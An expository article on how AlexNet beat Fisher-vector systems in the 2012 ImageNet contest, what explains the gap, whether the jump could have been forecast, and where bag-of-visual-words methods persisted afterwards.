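A sixth team, LEAR-XRCE, had an error of 34.5% with Fisher vectors and a simpler classifier. Every classification team except SuperVision therefore used Fisher vectors, and the best three of these teams finished within one percentage point of each other. SuperVision's extra images, from a later release of ImageNet, account for only 1.1 percentage points of its lead.

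The best Fisher vector entry in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, but the method may still have been improving. The XRCE/INRIA team reported that better SVM training had improved its results on the validation images by about two points. Its test error was still higher than Xerox's in 2011, so the added dog breeds may have made the contest harder. The 9.8-point gap between SuperVision and ISI is a safer measure of SuperVision's advantage over Fisher vectors, because both entries used the same images and training data.

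SuperVision did better on nearly all the classes. In a separate analysis, ImageNet found that SuperVision's largest lead over ISI was 52 percentage points, on weasels, and that it led by 39 points on Great Danes. ISI's largest lead was six points, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences. Statistics of unordered patches should work best on repeating patterns such as jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences, although leads this small may be chance.

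### How AlexNet works

The SuperVision team was Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and their network became known as AlexNet. Their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million adjustable weights.

AlexNet's input is the raw red, green and blue values of a 224-by-224-pixel square. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across this input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products. On a row of brightness values 2, 2, 9, 9, the filter (−1, 1) gives 0, 7, 0, so it responds to the jump from dark to bright. SIFT also measures changes in brightness, but Lowe chose its measurements by hand, while AlexNet learns its filters.

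Rectified units then replace negative results with zero. On the row 9, 9, 2, 2, the same filter gives 0, −7, 0, which becomes 0, 0, 0. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The team chose these units because they made training faster.

After some of the layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. A feature can then shift slightly without changing the result, much as a brightness change can move within a SIFT cell. The next layer applies its own filters to these responses, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those.

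Every unit in the three fully connected layers receives all the outputs of the previous layer. These outputs are still arranged by position, so the network can use the layout of the image. The final layer has one output per class, and a formula called softmax turns these outputs into probabilities. The five most probable classes are the network's guesses.

Training starts from random weights. The program runs the network on a labelled image, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct class, and adjusts all the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. The labels therefore affect every filter in AlexNet, whereas in a Fisher vector system they affect only the SVM at the end, because the Gaussian mixture is fitted to descriptors without them.

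A network with 60 million weights can memorise 1.2 million images instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The team used dropout and data augmentation to reduce this risk. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers each time the network processes a training image, so no unit can depend on particular others. Data augmentation adds copies of the training images that have been randomly cropped, mirrored or changed in colour. The program also averages its predictions over several crops of each test image. Training took about a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once.

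### What could explain the gap

On the 2010 data, AlexNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 83.0%. Sánchez and colleagues report 74.5% for their largest Fisher vectors, which used about a million numbers per image, and note that they trained without augmentation. The two systems also differed in depth, in how much they learned from labels and in their use of layout, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

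Averaging can mostly be ruled out as an explanation for SuperVision's low error in 2012. Its entry combined the predictions of several networks, which usually lowers the error. But *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) reports an error of 16.7% for a single network similar to AlexNet, trained on the 2012 data with slightly better cropping.

Depth alone wasn't enough either. Sánchez and colleagues compare results on a larger ImageNet task with about 10,000 classes, counting only the first guess. A nine-layer network that had first learned its features without labels classified 19.2% of the images correctly. Fisher vectors scored 21.9% on a harsher measure that gives every class equal weight. A version of AlexNet reached 32.6%. The two networks had very different designs, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that learning from labels made the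 difference.

### Adding a layer to Fisher vectors

In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman tested depth more directly in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, keeping hand-made descriptors but adding a layer. Their program computes Fisher vectors for many small, overlapping regions and reduces each vector to 1,000 numbers, one SVM score for each class. It then joins the scores of neighbouring regions and compresses them with PCA. Using the results as new descriptors, it computes a second Fisher vector for the whole image.

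On the 2010 data, the ordinary Fisher vector had a top-5 accuracy of 76.4%. The second-layer vector scored 77.7%, and the two joined together scored 79.2%. AlexNet scored 81.7% without averaging over crops of the test image, so adding the second layer closed about half the gap. Unlike the Fisher network, AlexNet also benefited from augmented training images.

This shows that much of the gap did not depend on replacing SIFT. It doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the new layer also used class labels to compress its vectors and took in larger areas of the image, and joining the two layers made the final SIFT vector more than twice as long.

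Simonyan and colleagues also multiplied the class probabilities from the Fisher network by those from their own copy of AlexNet. The combination reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the copy alone. The two systems evidently made some different mistakes, although averaging several convolutional networks also raises accuracy.

### Giving Fisher vectors the same augmentation

Chatfield and colleagues applied cropping and mirroring to both methods on VOC 2007. The scores are average precision:

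| Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, 512 words | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Medium-sized convolutional network | 77.0% | 79.9% |

Augmentation raised the scores of the Fisher vectors and the larger network by about three points each, so the gap between them stayed at about 12 points. The smaller network modelled on AlexNet scored 77.4% with augmentation, about nine points ahead of the Fisher vectors.

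The same experiments count against colour and the length of the image description as explanations for the network's lead. When the team retrained the network on grey images, it lost about three points but was still well ahead. A network with only 128 units in its last hidden layer scored 78.6%, while the Fisher vectors had about 84,000 numbers.

This comparison is seriously confounded because the networks had already been trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vector method used only the 5,011 training images of VOC. Some of the 12 points must come from this additional data. Even the networks in the "without augmentation" column had seen cropped, mirrored and recoloured images during their ImageNet training. The experiment shows what augmentation adds to each method on a small collection, but not how much of the 2012 gap would have remained if the Fisher vector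 teams had used augmentation on ImageNet.

### Learned features without the layout

AlexNet could use the position of every feature, which a Fisher vector for a whole image doesn't record. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a convolutional network without this advantage. BagNet is a modified version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, in which each feature can depend only on a small square patch of pixels. It describes each patch with 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for every class. BagNet then averages the scores over all the patches. Like a bag of visual words, it ignores where the patches are, though it doesn't assign them to words.

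| Patch size | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 17 by 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 87.6% |

Even the 33-pixel patches covered only about 2% of each 224-pixel-wide image. Brendel and Bethge say that BagNet with 17-pixel patches matched AlexNet, although SuperVision's averaged 2012 entry was about three points better. With 33-pixel patches, BagNet clearly beat that entry. Both patch sizes are close to the 24-pixel squares from which Simonyan and colleagues computed SIFT, so the small patches used before already contained enough information to reach this accuracy.

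BagNet's highest-scoring patches show some of that information. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The network had learned a reliable clue that has little to do with the fish and that nobody would have designed by hand.

A model could therefore match AlexNet without using the overall layout of the image. Brendel and Bethge go further and suggest that the progress since bag-of-features models came mostly from "better fine-tuning" and not from a different way of reaching decisions. That understates the change in how each patch was processed, since dozens of layers trained on labels had replaced a fixed descriptor. BagNet also benefited from advances in network design made after 2012, so comparing its accuracy with that of Fisher vectors doesn't isolate the effect of the features. The results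 fit the view that learning several layers together from labels was the main advantage, but none of these experiments varies depth and learning from labels separately.

BagNet's success also does not prove that ordinary networks ignore layout. Brendel and Bethge tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, by scrambling images while roughly preserving their local textures. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. When they masked parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16's scores was roughly the sum of the separate effects, as it would be in a bag of features. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the image interacted more.

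## Whether the change could have been forecast, and how complete it was

In early 2012, anyone predicting that year's ImageNet result had two earlier winning error rates to work from, 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Extending that trend gives 23.4% for 2012 and does not reach 16.4%, SuperVision's actual 2012 error, until about 2015. The earlier scores showed no sign of such a large drop. Neural networks were doing well elsewhere, but there were also good reasons to doubt that they would win on ImageNet.

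### Extending the trend

SuperVision's error was 9.4 points below that of the 2011 winner, which is about four years' progress at 2.4 points a year. It is more natural to assume that the error falls by a fixed proportion each year, because a fixed fall of 2.4 points would take it below zero by 2022. The 2011 error was about 91.5% of the 2010 error, and five more reductions of that size would take it from 25.8% to 16.5%. By this measure, SuperVision made about five years' progress in one.

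Both estimates rest on a single year's change, measured on different test images and partly different classes. The difference in images matters little. Sánchez and Perronnin's 2011 system had an error of 25.7% on the 2010 images, and AlexNet had 17.0% on the same images. By these figures, AlexNet's improvement equals 3.5 years of progress if the error falls by a fixed number of percentage points a year, and 4.5 years if it falls by a fixed proportion.

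The choice of earlier results matters much more:

| Earlier results used | Improvement per year | SuperVision's gain, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winners, 2010 and 2011 | 2.4 points | 3.9 |
| Xerox's Fisher vectors, 2010 and 2011 | 7.8 points | 1.2 |
| Best hand-designed features, 2010 and 2012 | 1.0 point | 9.8 |

Xerox's error fell from 33.6% to 25.8% in one year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted 18% for 2012. That is close to the actual result, but the forecaster would have been right for the wrong reason, because the best Fisher vector entry that year had an error of 26.2%. The last row includes the 26.2% result, which nobody could have known in early 2012.

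AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies past technologies to learn how abruptly AI might advance, made a similar calculation in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. Its general procedure (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*) is to work out how long the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, then subtract the time it actually took. The group counts a result as a substantial jump if the difference is at least ten years.

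AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate and four years ahead of the trend in its logarithm. These are the four and five years calculated above, minus the year that passed. It was six years ahead of the trend in the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of images per mistake. That number rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012. AI Impacts considers steady progress in the logarithm or the reciprocal more plausible than steady progress in the error rate, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

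AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump, but this doesn't show that the result was unsurprising, because very few results could have been ten-year jumps. At 2.4 points a year, even a system that made no mistakes would have represented less than 11 years' progress, or less than ten after the subtraction. If progress is measured by the logarithm of the error, the error would have had to fall below about 10%, and if by the reciprocal, below about 13%. AI Impacts also had only two earlier data points for AlexNet, the fewest its method allows, and it calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Most of its other trends, such as ship sizes and bridge spans, cover decades or centuries. It found jumps of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), having picked trends that looked likely to contain them.

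The rate of improvement before AlexNet was also a poor guide to the rate after it. Russakovsky and colleagues list winning error rates of 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, a fall of about five percentage points a year, which is twice the earlier rate.

### Signs that the method might change

Contest scores can't show that a different method is about to overtake the current one. A forecaster would have had to look at how neural networks were performing on other problems.

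Yann LeCun, who trained convolutional networks to read handwritten numbers in the late 1980s, was arguing for learned features well before the contest. In slides from March 2009, he called hand-made features followed by a generic classifier the traditional architecture, and he called learning the features "the next frontier" (LeCun, 2009).

Networks then began to win on small images. In 2010, a network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland set a record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Schmidhuber later argued, in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, that this record owed more to better use of modern hardware than to better algorithms. The critique is part of a dispute over credit, but the record was public in 2010. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and others at the same laboratory won four image recognition contests with a convolutional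 network trained on GPUs, as Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum.

According to Hsu, Hinton's students in Toronto had their first successes with GPU-trained networks in speech recognition, before they succeeded with images. Their success with speech made it less likely that the gains on digits and road signs came from some peculiarity of those images.

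Some people noticed the revival at the time. The 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning had four sessions on neural networks, and a report on the blog hunch.net suggested that they were making a comeback, though it might be too early to say. In 2012, LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng organised a summer school on deep learning and feature learning (IPAM, *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning*, 2012).

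The most direct evidence was Google's nine-layer network, which Quoc Le and colleagues tested on the ImageNet task with about 10,000 classes. The Fisher vector result that beat it appeared only in 2013, so the network looked stronger in 2012 than it does in hindsight. Educating Silicon's undated post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* is by a blogger who had been cautiously optimistic since hearing Hinton speak in 2007. The blogger reported becoming much more confident because Google had shown that the methods could grow by orders of magnitude and improve accordingly, but warned that training them still relied heavily on "black magic".

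Data and computing power had also changed. Hsu dates CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics chips for other uses, to 2007, and the completion of ImageNet to 2009. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that before then, labelled image collections typically held tens of thousands of pictures. Training a large convolutional network on more than a million labelled photographs had therefore been practical for only about three years. Earlier failures on small collections were weak evidence about how it would turn out.

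### Reasons for doubt

Those failures were real, however. In an interview quoted by Deep Dojo, a neural network researcher recalls that vision datasets used to have only a few thousand training images. On these, a convolutional network from around 1990 would have done much worse than a classical system. Hinton, quoted on the same site, says that in the 1990s other methods were easier for novices to use and did as well or better on many problems.

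Hand-made features also had a strong recent record. In 2007, Fisher vectors had no clear advantage over word counts, but by 2011 they had achieved the best result on ImageNet. They had benefited from larger training sets too, so the growth of data didn't obviously favour networks. The contests Cireşan won used much smaller datasets than ImageNet, and Hsu says his wins did not influence computer vision.

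Even the encouraging results from the 2011 machine learning conference were ambiguous. The hunch.net report highlighted a finding that single-layer networks could work surprisingly well. Another was that certain convolutional designs came close to the best results with random weights, without learning any features. A reader could reasonably have concluded that neither depth nor learned features were essential.

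Not all advocates of neural networks expected AlexNet's approach, either. In his 2009 slides, LeCun asked how to use unlabelled data, which was plentiful, and Google's network had begun by learning without labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet from random weights. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, they say that many researchers had wrongly concluded that training a deep network this way was too difficult.

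In the same prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators at about the time of AlexNet, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They add that most vision researchers believed in careful design by hand and assumed that examples and labels alone would never be enough. They were writing after their own approach had won. Pascal Fua, a vision researcher at EPFL in Lausanne who had stayed away from neural networks, gave a similar account to CVPR Daily (2020), recalling hearing as a doctoral student that they did not work and were best left alone. Fua had nothing to gain from admitting this, which makes the account more persuasive, but it is also a memory from decades later.

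By the middle of 2012, a careful forecaster could have given a convolutional network a fair chance of winning an ImageNet contest within a few years. Predicting an error of 16.4% that October would have been much harder for anyone outside Toronto. The SuperVision team was in a better position to predict it because the labels for the 2010 test images were public, so the team could compare its network with published results before the contest.

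### The reaction

Krizhevsky presented the result at a workshop at a computer vision conference in Florence in October 2012. Hsu writes that veteran researchers there weren't convinced, while LeCun, who was in the audience, called it a turning point. People there debated whether the success would extend to tasks such as finding objects within an image, and whether other groups could reproduce it. These accounts date from years later, and Hinton reviewed Hsu's text.

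On 23 November 2012, *The New York Times* ran a front-page article with the headline "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs". *Deep Learning 2012*, a review of the year, called the advances "a significant capability breakout", a rare event in research. It listed gains in image recognition last among its evidence, after a win in a Kaggle data science competition, wide adoption in speech recognition and support from industry. The review treated AlexNet as one of several successes that year.

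In *Deep Learning & Convolutional Networks In Vision*, from July 2013, LeCun (2013) dated the SIFT and k-means pipeline to "2006 - 2012", as if it were already over. LeCun was hardly neutral, but companies were moving in the same direction. That December, Braun (2013) mentioned in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS* stories that deep learning powered most of Google's image search, and reported that LeCun would head a new AI laboratory at Facebook. Fua remembers 2012 as a "tsunami" that led to a couple of difficult years for researchers who had built their careers on older methods.

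### The contests after 2012

The 2013 results showed that other groups could reproduce AlexNet's success. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and say that the vast majority used convolutional networks. Nine of the 18 teams in the classification contest had errors below SuperVision's 16.4%. Amsterdam's error fell from 29.6% to 14.3% in a year, and Oxford's from 27.0% to 15.2%. A team from the University of Tokyo had an error of 24.4%, which would have won in 2011 but placed 14th in 2013.

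The change took longer in object detection, where a program must mark the position of every object as well as name it. Amsterdam won the 2013 detection contest with a mean average precision of 22.6%. Its system encoded hand-made colour descriptors over a spatial pyramid at many candidate positions in each image, and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores afterwards. In 2014, Google reached 43.9% with convolutional networks and outside training data. Almost all the teams in that year's contests used convolutional networks, though at least two of the 36 still listed the 2010 Fisher vector paper among their main references, alongside work on convolutional networks.

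In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Errors did fall quickly, but better designs also contributed. Google's winning classification network in 2014 was deeper and wider than earlier ones without needing much extra computation.

The SVM, already part of the old pipeline, made it easier to switch to convolutional networks. In April 2014, the research blog Nuit Blanche (2014) discussed a paper by a group at KTH in Stockholm, who had passed features from OverFeat, an existing convolutional network, to an SVM. The group found the results good enough to put the word "astounding" in the paper's title. A laboratory that already used SVMs could therefore replace its image descriptions and keep its classifier, without training a large network.

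### Where visual words lasted

Local descriptors held their lead for longer in image retrieval, the task for which Sivic and Zisserman had designed *Video Google*. A common test is the Holidays collection, in which a program has to find other photographs of the same scene. INRIA's *State of the art the Holidays dataset* lists the published scores, including these:

| Method | Year | Mean average precision |
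|---|---|---|
| Visual words with finer matching and a geometric check | 2008 | 75.1% |
| Selective matching of local descriptors | 2013 | 88.0% |
| Convolutional features, pooled without their order | 2014 | 80.2% |
| Fisher vectors of SIFT, followed by learned network layers | 2015 | 84.7% |
| Local descriptors with pairwise geometric matching | 2015 | 89.2% |

Two years after AlexNet, the convolutional method still performed much worse than the best methods based on local descriptors. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the convolutional method described each image with only 2,048 numbers, while methods that match individual patches usually store far more. In 2012, a Fisher vector with about 262,000 numbers scored 68.9%, so learned features were already much better for their size.

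Networks may have taken longer to win at retrieval than at classification because retrieval depends on details that classification training teaches them to ignore. A network trained to give the same label to two differently shaped cups learns to ignore details that tell them apart, but a search for one particular cup needs those details. Matching individual patches preserves many of them.

Two of the methods in the table are hybrids. Lazebnik, who had helped develop spatial pyramids, also helped develop the 2014 method. It computes convolutional features for patches of several sizes, then ignores where the patches were in the image, as a bag of visual words does. Perronnin and Diane Larlus's 2015 method starts with SIFT and Fisher vectors and feeds the result into trained network layers. A third hybrid, also from 2015, combined visual words with convolutional features and other descriptions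 of the image, and scored 88.0%.

Robots that build a map as they move have a similar retrieval problem. They must recognise when they have returned to a place so that they can correct errors in their estimated position. ORB-SLAM, an open-source mapping program from 2015, recognises places with a bag of visual words. It uses short binary descriptors instead of SIFT descriptors, so a modest processor can compute and compare them quickly. Its 2021 successor, ORB-SLAM3, still uses a bag of visual words to recognise places.

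Convolutional networks almost completely replaced bags of visual words for naming what a photograph shows. Stan Birchfield spent 12 years writing a computer vision textbook that came out in 2018. In its successor, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) writes that the earlier book was already somewhat obsolete when it was published, and that deep learning "eclipsed nearly all of the old methods". An AI model helped to structure the new book, so its contents are only a rough guide to what a human specialist would choose to teach. Image classification appears only in the part on deep learning. The part on classical 3D vision has a section on SIFT, for matching points between photographs, and k-means and Gaussian mixture models share a chapter on clustering. No chapter or section title mentions visual words, spatial pyramids or Fisher vectors.
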